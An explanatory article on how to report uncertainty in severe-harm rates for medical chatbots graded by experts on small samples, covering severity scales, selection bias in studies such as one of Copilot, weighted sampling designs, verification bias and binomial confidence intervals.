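# Reporting uncertainty when severe-harm rates for AI systems come from small expert-graded samples

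## How expert grades become a severe-harm rate

A severe-harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs, cases or conversations that experts judge capable of causing severe harm. Researchers publish such rates for chatbots that answer medical questions, and AI developers use similar figures in their safety reports. The unit matters because 20% of cases can mean something very different from 20% of outputs or conversations. A *case* is one independent scenario, question or patient story, however many times researchers run it. Most of these figures are based on a small number of expert readings, because it takes a specialist to tell whether a fluent paragraph about a blood thinner could put someone in intensive care.

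Take an invented example. A hospital wants to know whether patients can safely ask a chatbot about their medicines. Its staff put 500 questions to the chatbot and collect 500 answers. Three experts read 20 of the answers and between them call 4 severe. Four out of 20 is 20%, so the hospital's report announces "20% severe harm". Seven steps lead to that figure, and each can go wrong:

1. The *target population* is all the outputs or uses that the rate should describe. It might be these 500 answers, or every answer the chatbot will ever give a patient, and if the authors don't choose, readers will probably assume the larger one.
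2. The *selection rule* is the procedure that decided which answers the experts saw. Those 20 answers are the *graded subsample*, and if someone picked them because they looked alarming, the rate describes alarming-looking answers.
3. The grading scale separates severe from moderate harm. With a vague boundary, two careful experts can put the same answer on different sides of it.
4. Combining the raters turns three grades per answer into one verdict. A stricter or looser rule can halve or nearly double the rate.
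5. The *point estimate* is the single number reported as the rate, here 20%. It looks firmer than it is: one severe answer more or fewer moves it by five percentage points.
6. The interval is a range around the point estimate. It can be worthless if the earlier steps broke the assumptions behind it.
7. The public claim is the sentence that other people repeat. "Four of 20 graded answers could cause severe harm if a patient followed them" easily becomes "a fifth of answers harm patients".

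As a last step, a developer may also compare the rate with a *release threshold*, a level fixed in advance at which it adds safeguards or withholds the model. An error of a few percentage points can put the rate on the wrong side of the threshold.

The rule for combining the experts' grades can change the severe-harm rate substantially. Suppose all three experts marked 2 answers severe, two of the three marked another 2, and only one expert marked each of 3 more. By majority vote, 4 answers are severe, which gives the hospital's 20%. The rate would have been 10% if the hospital had required unanimity, and 35% if one vote were enough. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical recommendations by language models, counted a recommendation as severe only if every rater graded it so, and otherwise moved it to a lower level. That rule is defensible, but it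 lowers the rate, and readers need to know about it to compare the result with those of other studies.

### Why experts grade so few answers

If an expert takes ten minutes to check one answer against the prescribing information, three experts need 10 hours in total to check 20 answers and 250 hours to check all 500. Using a single expert would take a third of the time, but nobody would know how much the result depended on that person's opinions.

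Real workloads are this large or larger. Wu and colleagues needed 29 physicians for 100 patient cases. The physicians made 12,747 annotations on 4,249 possible medical actions, three for each action. Wu and colleagues thought manual review of individual outputs could not scale to large datasets or keep up with new models, so they had the physicians grade a fixed menu of actions once, then checked which of those actions each model recommended. Hospitals had the same problem before chatbots existed. England and Wales produce about 100,000 reports of patient-safety incidents a month (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018, *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*), far too many to investigate one by one. Another way to reduce the workload is to use an *automated rater*, a model or classifier that labels outputs in place of a human expert, though somebody then has to check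 its labels against expert grades.

Twenty answers might give a fair idea of a chatbot's average quality, since each one contributes to the average. Severe harm is harder to measure when it is rare. If 1 answer in 100 is severe, a random draw of 20 will contain no severe answers about four times in five, and the hospital would report 0%. Even very large collections can contain too few serious cases. The *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers 1.66 million incidents reported by hospitals, but the yearly counts of moderate to severe harm were so small that the agency merged all levels of harm into one category for its charts.

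The other difficulty is that severity is a judgement. An expert who grades a chatbot's answer has to imagine the patient, including their age, their kidney function and perhaps whether a pharmacist would notice the mistake. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave 287 Korean nurses the same nine written incidents to grade. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose "sentinel event", the category for errors that may have contributed to a death. Presumably they differed over what would happen next.

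### Two severity scales

Researchers who grade medical chatbots have borrowed their scales from hospital incident reporting. One is in the World Health Organization's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009). The other, which researchers often adapt, is the harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), an early study of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues based their scale on those used by AHRQ and the US Food and Drug Administration.

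| Level | WHO | AHRQ-based version in Bickmore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, no treatment needed | No harm |
| Mild | Mild symptoms, minimal or short-term loss of function, little or no intervention | Bodily or psychological injury |
| Moderate | Further treatment or surgery, a longer hospital stay, or permanent or long-term harm | Injury that impairs functional ability or quality of life |
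| Severe | Life-saving or other major intervention, shortened life expectancy, or major permanent or long-term harm | Injury, including pain or disfigurement, that substantially interferes with functional ability or quality of life |
| Death | The incident probably caused death or brought it forward | Death |

The scales in the two columns can give different grades for the same patient. WHO's levels combine how bad the harm is, how long it lasts and what treatment it calls for. AHRQ took duration out of its scale in 2012 and made it a separate question (AHRQ 2012). AHRQ also grades *residual* harm, which is the harm that remains after staff have discovered the incident and tried to limit the damage. If a patient takes an overdose on a chatbot's advice, spends two days on a ventilator and recovers almost completely, the harm is severe on WHO's scale because the patient needed life-saving treatment,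 but it could be mild on AHRQ's.

Pressure ulcers harm the patient by definition, yet reporters using AHRQ's scale entered "no harm" for 19,664 of 81,427 pressure-ulcer incidents, about 24%. AHRQ attributed this to reporters misreading the question and entering "no harm" because the patients had recovered.

A severe-harm rate depends on the boundary between moderate and severe harm, which both scales define with an adverb or an adjective. On the WHO scale, permanent harm is moderate and *major* permanent harm is severe. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, found that people using the 2012 version had trouble telling moderate harm from the adjacent levels. In three of their nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score.

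WHO's general definition of harm includes psychological harm, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the severity levels use only physical outcomes. An answer that caused lasting depression would therefore have no obvious place on that scale. The version that Bickmore's team used does mention psychological injury.

### Potential, likely and actual harm

WHO wrote its harm levels for incidents in which harm has already occurred. Studies of chatbots mostly use them to grade harm that could occur, so the percentage reflects possible harm rather than observed harm.

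WHO has separate terms for these possibilities, and one of its examples is a blood transfusion. If a nurse connects the wrong unit of blood to a patient's line and someone catches it before the infusion starts, that is a near miss. If the blood goes in but happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. A chatbot's answer that no patient has read is at an earlier stage than any of these, and is closest to what WHO calls a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm.

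People use "harm rate" for at least three quantities. Potential harm is how bad the outcome could be if someone followed the advice. Likely harm also accounts for the chance of that outcome. Actual harm is what happened to real people. The study of voice assistants measured potential harm. Its 54 participants attempted 394 tasks, completed 168 of them, and said what they would do based on the assistant's information. An internist and a pharmacist then rated the worst harm that could result if someone took that action, possibly repeatedly. They judged that 27 of the actions could have ended in death, though nobody carried them out and nobody died. The rate depends heavily on the denominator, since those 27 actions are 16% of the completed tasks but 7% of all the tasks attempted.

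Potential and likely harm can differ widely. In a 2024 study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, experts' ratings put severe harm or death at 22% irrespective of likelihood, but a high likelihood of any harm at only 3%. As a made-up example for the hospital, suppose 20% of answers really are capable of causing severe harm, one patient in ten acts on such an answer without checking, and one in fifty of those patients comes to severe harm. Then 0.04% of answers, or 1 in 2,500, lead to severe harm, which could still be a lot of people if there are millions of users. But grading only the answers provides no evidence for the one in ten or the one in fifty.

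Measuring actual harm also requires judgement, since someone has to decide whether the advice caused the outcome and whether the patient would have been fine otherwise. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, a review of health records, the doctors who read the records and the study team agreed in only 69% of 335 cases on whether avoidable harm was present.

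### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose 100 of the hospital's 500 answers are severe, and the staff draw their 20 at random. They will find 4 severe answers on average, but about nine times in ten they will find anywhere from 2 to 7, and so report a rate from 10% to 35%, even with the same chatbot and the same experts. This variation due to the chance selection of answers is called *random error*. It shrinks slowly as the sample grows. As a rule of thumb, halving it takes four times as many answers.

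A 95% confidence interval expresses the size of this luck. For 4 severe answers out of 20, one standard method gives an interval of roughly 6% to 44%. If many hospitals drew samples and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their hospital, provided the method's assumptions hold. A common misreading is that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 6% and 44%. For safety purposes, the top end of the interval usually matters most. An *upper bound* is the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. In this example, a hospital that would find a 40% rate unacceptable has not yet ruled it out.

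"If its assumptions hold" is carrying a lot of weight in that definition. The simple calculation for the hospital needs at least these:

- Every answer had the same *inclusion probability*, the chance of being chosen for grading. In a random draw of 20 from 500 that chance is 4%.
- The answers are independent of one another. If the 20 were really 4 questions asked five times each, answers to the same question would tend to fail together. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones collected, might then be nearer 4 than 20.
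- The grades are right. A rater's *sensitivity* is the share of truly severe outputs that the rater marks severe, and *specificity* is the share of other outputs that the rater marks as not severe. Give 20 harmless answers to a rater with 90% specificity and on average 2 will come back as severe.

When one of these fails, the interval is usually too narrow or in the wrong place. *Bias* is error that pushes in the same direction every time, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. If the staff did choose the 20 most alarming answers, and the other 480 contain nothing severe, the true rate is 4 in 500, or 0.8%, far below the interval of 6% to 44%. Grading the 80 most alarming answers would give 4 in 80, or 5%, with a much narrower interval of about 1.4% to 12% that still excludes the true rate.

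AHRQ's more than two million incident reports have the same problem on a larger scale. The agency warns that nobody can use them to calculate how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary and there is usually no count of the patients who could have had an incident. The share of incidents with reported harm fell from 42.3% in 2010 to 14.4% in 2019, then rose to 38.6% in 2020. Hospitals may have changed, but a change in the mix of hospitals and incidents in the reports seems at least as likely an explanation. The 2020 figure is based on 82,526 incidents, so a conventional 95% interval would extend about a third of a percentage point either way, but it would not measure the bias from which incidents get reported.

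## How the graded answers are chosen

Andrikyan and colleagues based their published 22% severe-harm rate for Microsoft's Copilot on 20 answers, which three of the researchers picked because something about them looked wrong. The percentage may well be right for those 20, but it is not a valid estimate for the chatbot's answers in general. More raters or a better confidence interval would not have corrected for this selection.

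### The Copilot study

Andrikyan's team tested how a search engine's chatbot answers patients' questions about their medicines. They took the 50 drugs that US doctors most often prescribed to outpatients in 2020 and asked the chatbot 10 common patient questions about each, such as how to take the drug, what side effects it has and whether it mixes with alcohol. This gave them 500 answers, all from April 2023, two months after Microsoft launched the chatbot.

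The team first checked the quality of the full set. A medical student split each answer into statements and compared them with the patient information on the website drugs.com, and a pharmacist and a physician reviewed the comparisons. An answer's accuracy was the share of its matched statements that agreed with the website, with partial credit for partly right statements. Median accuracy was 100% and the mean was 88.7%. Of the 484 answers that the team could score for accuracy, 126 had at least one statement that was wrong or partly wrong, and 16 scored zero.

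Three of the authors then picked only 20 answers to be rated for harm, choosing them for low accuracy, low completeness or an apparent risk to patients. Those criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, given that 126 answers had some inaccuracy. Seven experts in medication safety rated each of the 20, which gave 140 ratings per criterion. They put 22% at death or severe harm (95% confidence interval 10% to 40%), 42% at mild or moderate harm (25% to 60%) and 36% at no harm.

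The seven experts were the paper's seven authors. The paper states that only its authors completed the survey, so the three who had picked the answers presumably rated them too. The experts had prescribing information and clinical guidelines to hand and could not see one another's responses. This would have stopped them from copying each other, but three of them already knew that these answers had been singled out as bad.

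Andrikyan and colleagues were open about most of this. Their abstract ties the percentages to the subset of 20 answers, a qualification that is lost when a headline omits the word "subset". They explain in the discussion that they prioritised qualitative analysis over quantifying risk across all the answers. Tayyar Madabushi and Jones (2024) warned in an editorial in the same issue, *Large language models in healthcare information research*, that the ratings were not representative of the 500 answers and suggested reading them as potential "worst case scenarios".

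The study is now dated. In June 2024, some of the same researchers asked Copilot and Google's Gemini about 20 cancer drugs. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. The questions, drugs and reference texts differed from those in the earlier study, so Copilot's rise from 88.7% is only weak evidence that it had improved. The newer study did not assess harm directly, so there is no newer severe-harm rate to compare with the 22%. The systems it tested are also old by now.

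### From 20 answers to 500

The interval of 10% to 40% comes from a *bootstrap*, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and records how much the result varies. Andrikyan's team drew 10,000 samples, all from the 20 answers they had picked, without any of the other 480. The interval therefore describes how the 22% might have varied if the team had happened to pick a different 20 from a large pool of equally worrying answers.

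Without assumptions about the other 480 answers, the 20 graded answers establish only that the severe-harm rate across all 500 is between 0.9% and 97%. Twenty-two percent of 20 is 4.4 answers, which isn't a whole number because the 22% is a share of ratings (about 31 of the 140) rather than of answers. The rate in the full set is therefore 4.4 out of 500 if none of the other 480 answers was severe, and 484.4 out of 500 if all of them were.

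Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the general form of this calculation. If experts grade a fraction *f* of the outputs and find a rate *r* among them, the rate *R* in the whole set satisfies

*f* × *r* ≤ *R* ≤ *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*)

They call these limits *identification bounds* and distinguish them from confidence intervals. The bounds don't involve probability. If the grades are right, the true rate must lie within them. The distance between the bounds is always the ungraded fraction, here 96 percentage points. To reduce it to 10 points, the experts would have had to grade 450 of the 500 answers.

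Nobody thinks that 97% of Copilot's answers were dangerous, but ruling that out requires an assumption that can itself be disputed. One such assumption is that an answer with a perfect accuracy score can't be severely harmful. Counting the 358 answers with perfect scores as not severe lowers the upper bound to just under 30%. But Andrikyan and colleagues themselves gave reasons to doubt this assumption. Their accuracy score ignored any statement that had no counterpart on drugs.com, and an answer can be accurate in everything it mentions while omitting a crucial warning.

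A more convincing assumption is that the selected answers were, on average, at least as dangerous as the rest. The researchers were looking for harmful answers, although two of their three selection criteria concerned quality rather than harm. If the assumption is right, the severe-harm rate in all 500 answers was between 0.9% and the published 22%.

### Designs that support a rate

Random selection removes the need for assumptions like these. In the simplest design, *simple random sampling*, the hospital from the earlier example would number its 500 answers and have a computer randomly pick which ones to grade. Over many such samples, the average rate of severe answers would match the rate in the full set, whatever the answers are like. But when severe answers are rare, a small sample will often contain none.

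*Stratified sampling* makes better use of what the hospital already knows. The staff sort all 500 answers into groups, called strata, by a feature they can see for every answer, such as the drug or the type of question. They draw answers at random within each group, then average the groups' rates in proportion to the groups' sizes. The sorting can be crude. Choi and colleagues sorted AI models' answers to test questions by the models' stated confidence, which was often far too high. On one set of questions, the worst model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 percentage points. The estimates in their simulations still had almost no bias, because they used confidence only to group the answers and drew the ones to check at random within each group.

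When no useful feature exists yet, *two-phase sampling* can create one. A cheap rater, such as a student, a keyword filter or an AI model, first rates every output. Experts then grade a random sample in which outputs flagged as suspicious are more likely to be included. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a version in which an AI judge rates every output and humans review a sample.

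What makes all of these designs work is that every output in the target population has an inclusion probability that is known and above zero. An output that had a one-in-eight chance of selection stands for eight outputs, itself and seven like it that nobody read. Adding up on that basis gives *inverse-probability weighting*:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of outputs in the target population, and the sum runs over the graded ones. For each graded output *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the experts called it severe and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is its inclusion probability.

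Suppose a pharmacist skims the hospital's 500 answers and flags 100 as suspicious. The staff draw 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers at random, and the experts find 10 severe answers in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample.

| Group | Answers | Graded | Severe | Inclusion probability | Weight | Estimated severe answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
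| Unflagged | 400 | 50 | 0 | 0.125 | 8 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. Dividing the 10 severe answers by the 100 graded ones would instead give 10%, because flagged answers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the full set.

The 4% estimate is less certain than it looks, mainly because of the unflagged group. One more severe answer among the 50 graded flagged answers would have raised the estimate to 4.4%, while one among the 50 graded unflagged answers would have raised it to 5.6%. Even though the unflagged sample contained no severe answers, there could be about 21 among all 400 unflagged answers at 95% confidence, which would add 4.2 percentage points. The flagged group could contain about 28 severe answers rather than 20, which would add only 1.6 points. The usual variance formula for stratified samples leaves out the uncertainty from the unflagged group.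 Because no severe answers were found there, the formula assigns that group zero variance and gives an interval of roughly 2.4% to 5.6% based only on variation in the flagged group.

#### Weighting in practice

Two recent AI safety studies show that weighting can move a result substantially in either direction. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. It deliberately oversampled skills with scripts and rare vulnerability types to have enough of each to study. It also took half its sample from each of two marketplaces, although one held 64.4% of all the skills. It therefore gave each skill from the larger marketplace a weight of 0.644/0.50, or 1.29, and each skill from the smaller one a weight of 0.71. Combining these weights with those for scripts lowered the vulnerability rate from 38.7%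 to 27.3%.

In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models take harmful actions when they have access to software tools, correcting for how the sample was drawn raised the estimated share of harmful responses. A human rater checked 83 responses in Portuguese, drawn from four groups defined by an automated rater's verdict, and judged 40 of them (48%) harmful. Only 45 of the 83 came from the two groups the automated rater had classed as harmful, though those groups held about 95% of all 16,822 responses. Weighting each group by its true size gave a harmful share of 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%.

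Selection probabilities can also vary from item to item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, measures the share of each day's views that go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by the sum of a small constant and a risk score from a separate model. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even new items that have no score yet. The risk score is used only to choose the sample, and the weighting cancels its influence on the estimate, so a deterioration in the risk model tends to widen the interval but does not bias the estimate.

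In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, precision dropped sharply when the sampling favoured items with high risk scores too strongly. An item with a one-in-1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 items when selected, so a single violation among the low-risk items can dominate a day's result. Dobi and colleagues check for this using a standard approximation of the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the hospital's 100 graded answers, with weights of 2 and 8, this is about 74.

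Pinterest's choice to count views would matter for chatbots too. If the rate is meant to describe what patients experience, an answer about a common painkiller that a million patients read should count for more than an answer that ten people read. Andrikyan and colleagues gave each of their 500 combinations of drug and question equal weight. Even a perfect random sample of the 500 would have described that set, and the mix of questions patients ask could be quite different.

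#### Repairing a picked sample

Researchers who have already picked their worst answers can still estimate a severe-harm rate. They treat the picked answers as a separate group, in which each answer has a weight of 1 because the experts graded all of them. They then draw a random sample from the remaining answers. In the Copilot study, they could have drawn 60 of the remaining 480, each with a weight of 8. If the raters had found one severe answer among the 60, the estimate would have been (4.4 + 8)/500, or about 2.5%. The seven experts would have had to read three times as many answers as they already had, but still far fewer than all 500.

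### Dividing the grading effort

Evaluators must then decide how many answers to grade in each group. *Proportional allocation* follows the size of the groups, so if 20% of answers are flagged, 100 grades would go to 20 flagged and 80 unflagged answers. *Neyman allocation* gives more grades to groups that are large and mixed, because a few grades are enough to estimate the severe-harm rate in a group where nearly all the answers have the same grade. The number of grades is proportional to the size of the group times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's severe-harm rate.

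Suppose 20% of the hospital's flagged answers are severe. If 1% of unflagged answers are severe, Neyman's rule splits the 100 grades almost exactly 50–50. It puts about 66 grades in the unflagged group if the rate there is 4%, and about 33 if the rate is 0.25%. So the best split depends on the severe-harm rates the hospital is trying to estimate.

Choi and colleagues get around this with a pilot. Experts first grade 10 answers from each group, and the results determine how the remaining grades are divided. A pilot of 10 will often contain no severe answers, and Neyman's rule would then assign that group no further grades, so the experts would miss any severe answers left in it. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues add half a case to the count of severe answers and one to the sample size, so that 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. If the hospital's pilot found 2 severe answers in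 the flagged group and none in the unflagged group, it would grade about 35 flagged and 65 unflagged answers in total.

The pilot results influenced how many more answers the experts graded, so averaging all the grades in a group can bias the final estimate. Choi and colleagues instead count the pilot answers as they are and use only the later grades to estimate the rest of the group.

A poor allocation can make stratified sampling less accurate than simple random sampling. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% correctly. They simulated an auditor who could check only 200 of the responses, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. Checking equal numbers from each confidence group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error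 of about 2.8. Most of the model's answers were in one or two groups, so the equal split took much of its sample from groups that were nearly empty. Proportional allocation reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge reduced it to 2.41.

The equal split suits the hospital better because its severe answers are concentrated in a small group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* similarly argues that varying the share of human reviews between groups saves the most effort when the AI judge predicts human ratings well in some groups and badly in others. Most of the reviews should then go to the groups where it predicts badly. Neyman's rule minimises the expected error of the estimate, but a hospital that mostly wants to rule out a high rate for safety is limited by the unflagged answers it hasn't graded, and should probably grade more of them than the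 rule suggests.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long known this problem from diagnostic tests. To measure a screening test's accuracy, they compare its results with those of a definitive examination such as a biopsy. But biopsies are unpleasant and expensive, so doctors mostly order them for people whose screening result was abnormal. Studying only the people who had the biopsy leads to an error called *verification bias*. Choi and colleagues point out that the same error occurs when people use an AI model's confidence to choose which of its answers to check.

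Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with the same group sizes as the hospital's. A clinic screens 500 people for cancer by imaging, and 100 have abnormal images. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

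After weighting, the 50 cancers represent about 67 among all the people with abnormal images, and the 5 represent 50 among all those with normal ones. Imaging would then detect 67 of 117 cancers, so sensitivity falls to 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The share of people with cancer, which is the counterpart of a severe-harm rate, falls from 48% of those with biopsies to 23% of everyone screened.

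Cronin and Vickers argued, however, that the correction is unreliable when there are only a few missed cases in the normal group, and they did not recommend it. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 missed cancers instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with 1 it would be 87%. A published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. They also simulated a screening study with 5,000 participants, of whom 10% had the definitive examination. The corrected measure of the test's accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people who all had the examination.

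The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's 4%. Weighting removes the bias, but it doesn't add information about a group from which the experts have read few answers. Screening for severe harm is also like screening for cancer in that a good first-phase rater leaves few severe answers unflagged, which makes the estimate unstable.

The correction also requires that nothing except the test result influenced who had the biopsy. If doctors also sent people with normal images but worrying symptoms for biopsy, the 40 biopsies would overstate the cancers among the 400. Similarly, if the hospital's experts look through the unflagged answers and choose 50 "interesting" ones, weighting each by 8 no longer gives a valid estimate. Missing results can bias the estimate even when the sample is drawn carefully. In a cervical screening study in India, *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, some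 women did not attend the follow-up examination and others refused a biopsy. The researchers weighted the 670 women who had biopsy results up to the 781 who attended, and then up to the full 2,331. That works only if, among women with the same test results, those who stayed away were as likely to be ill as those who attended.

### What deliberate picking is good for

Looking for the worst answers is still useful for showing that a chatbot can give dangerous advice at all, because one confirmed case is enough and picking answers that look dangerous is by far the fastest way to find one. In the hospital's example, 20 of the 500 answers are severe, so a random sample of 20 would contain 0.8 severe answers on average. If all 20 severe answers are among the 100 flagged ones, a random sample of 20 flagged answers would contain about 4 on average.

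Picked cases also help show why a system fails. Andrikyan and colleagues reviewed Copilot's poor answers and found that it used outdated limits for when people with weak kidneys can take metformin, a diabetes drug. Asked whether hydrochlorothiazide was suitable for someone who already had kidney failure, it discussed using the drug to treat kidney failure. It also told patients that albuterol, an asthma drug, has no interaction with alcohol, and then described harmful effects of combining them. An engineer could address each of these errors. A random sample of 20 answers, most of them fine, would probably have revealed fewer.

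Cases that were picked rather than randomly sampled can still give a lower bound on the rate of severe harm. If experts confirm 5 severe answers in a set of 500, the rate in that set is at least 1%, however the experts found those answers. That may be enough for a decision if 1% is already too high.

### Questions chosen to cause trouble

Selection can happen in the choice of prompts, before there are any answers. For an audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues put 50 prompts about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots in February 2025. They had all 250 answers graded, by two experts per subject, so there was no selection among answers. The experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. "Problematic"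 is broader than severe harm and includes answers that could steer someone towards a treatment that doesn't work.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the prompts resembled common health questions but were designed to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. The researchers also chose subjects in which misinformation was already common. They acknowledged that real questions are not always adversarial and that their approach may have overstated the rate of problematic answers. The systems were already old at the time of the study. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022, among the five.

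The 19.6% figure is a complete count for these prompts and these chatbots. As a rate for patients' questions, it has the same defect as the 22% from the Copilot study, except that the unseen part is now all the questions that weren't asked. The type of prompt clearly mattered, since 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were responses to open-ended prompts. If half the prompts were open-ended, the highly problematic share was 32% for those and 7% for closed ones. Users who asked four closed questions for every open-ended one would then get highly problematic answers about 12% of the time, with the same chatbots and the same graders.

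Reweighting the mix of open and closed questions would not undo the straining, which affected both kinds. The strained rate is not an upper limit either, because a determined user could find worse prompts than these 50. Developers' *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has the same difficulty. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, the share of such attempts that work. They argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things. A model that fails on 10% of one team's prompts may be safer or more dangerous than one that fails on 5% of another's. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, researchers would have to sample real users' questions with known probabilities of selection, and usually only the companies that run the chatbots have the logs to do this.

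## Confidence intervals when severe cases are few or absent

Suppose the hospital's staff drew 20 of the 500 answers at random, no two answers are related, and the experts' grades are right. The only error left comes from which answers happened to be drawn, and a confidence interval can describe it. Statisticians have several formulas that give nearly the same interval for 400 severe answers in 2,000. The formulas disagree more for four, one or none in 20, and the best-known one performs worst there.

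### Four formulas

Let *k* be the number of severe answers, *n* the number graded and *p̂* = *k*/*n* the observed rate. For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

The *Wald interval*, or normal approximation, is the one in most textbooks:

*p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The 95% Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. It also treats the observed rate as the true rate when calculating the spread of that curve. For 4 severe answers in 20, the interval is 20% ± 17.5 percentage points, or 2.5% to 37.5%.

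The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but not the shortcut. Take each possible true rate in turn, work out the spread that this rate would produce, and keep the rate if the observed 20% lies within 1.96 of those spreads. The rates that survive run between

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 4 severe answers in 20, the Wilson interval is 8% to 42%. Its centre is about 25%, above the observed 20%, as if the experts had graded four more answers and found two of them severe. The *Agresti–Coull interval* simplifies this method by adding those four answers to the data and then applying the Wald formula.

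The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities in place of the bell curve. Its limits are the rates that satisfy

P(*k* or more severe answers, if the rate is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(*k* or fewer severe answers, if the rate is the upper limit) = 0.025

where the probability of exactly *j* severe answers at rate *p* is C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and C(*n*, *j*) counts the ways to pick *j* answers out of *n*. The method needs only independent answers with the same chance of being severe. In return for a somewhat wider interval, it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate.

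The *Beta-Bernoulli interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before grading. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible (a uniform prior), the distribution after grading is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% *credible interval*. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is not a valid reading of a confidence interval.

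| Severe answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 20 | 2.5% to 37.5% | 8.1% to 41.6% | 5.7% to 43.7% | 8.2% to 41.9% |
| 1 in 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

With one severe answer out of 20, the Wald interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. Authors sometimes cut it off at 0%, but the upper limit is still about nine percentage points lower than with the other methods. With no severe answers, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 answers are enough to show that the chatbot never gives a severe one.

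### How often the intervals contain the true rate

*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the true rate. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers are severe. About 82% of random samples of 20 answers will then contain no severe answer, and each of those samples has a Wald interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate about 18% of the time.

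The Wald interval's coverage is better at higher rates, but still not good. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) calculated coverage for samples of exactly 20. Averaged over true rates, the Wald interval contained the true rate 85.1% of the time, though its coverage fell to near zero when that rate was close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3%.

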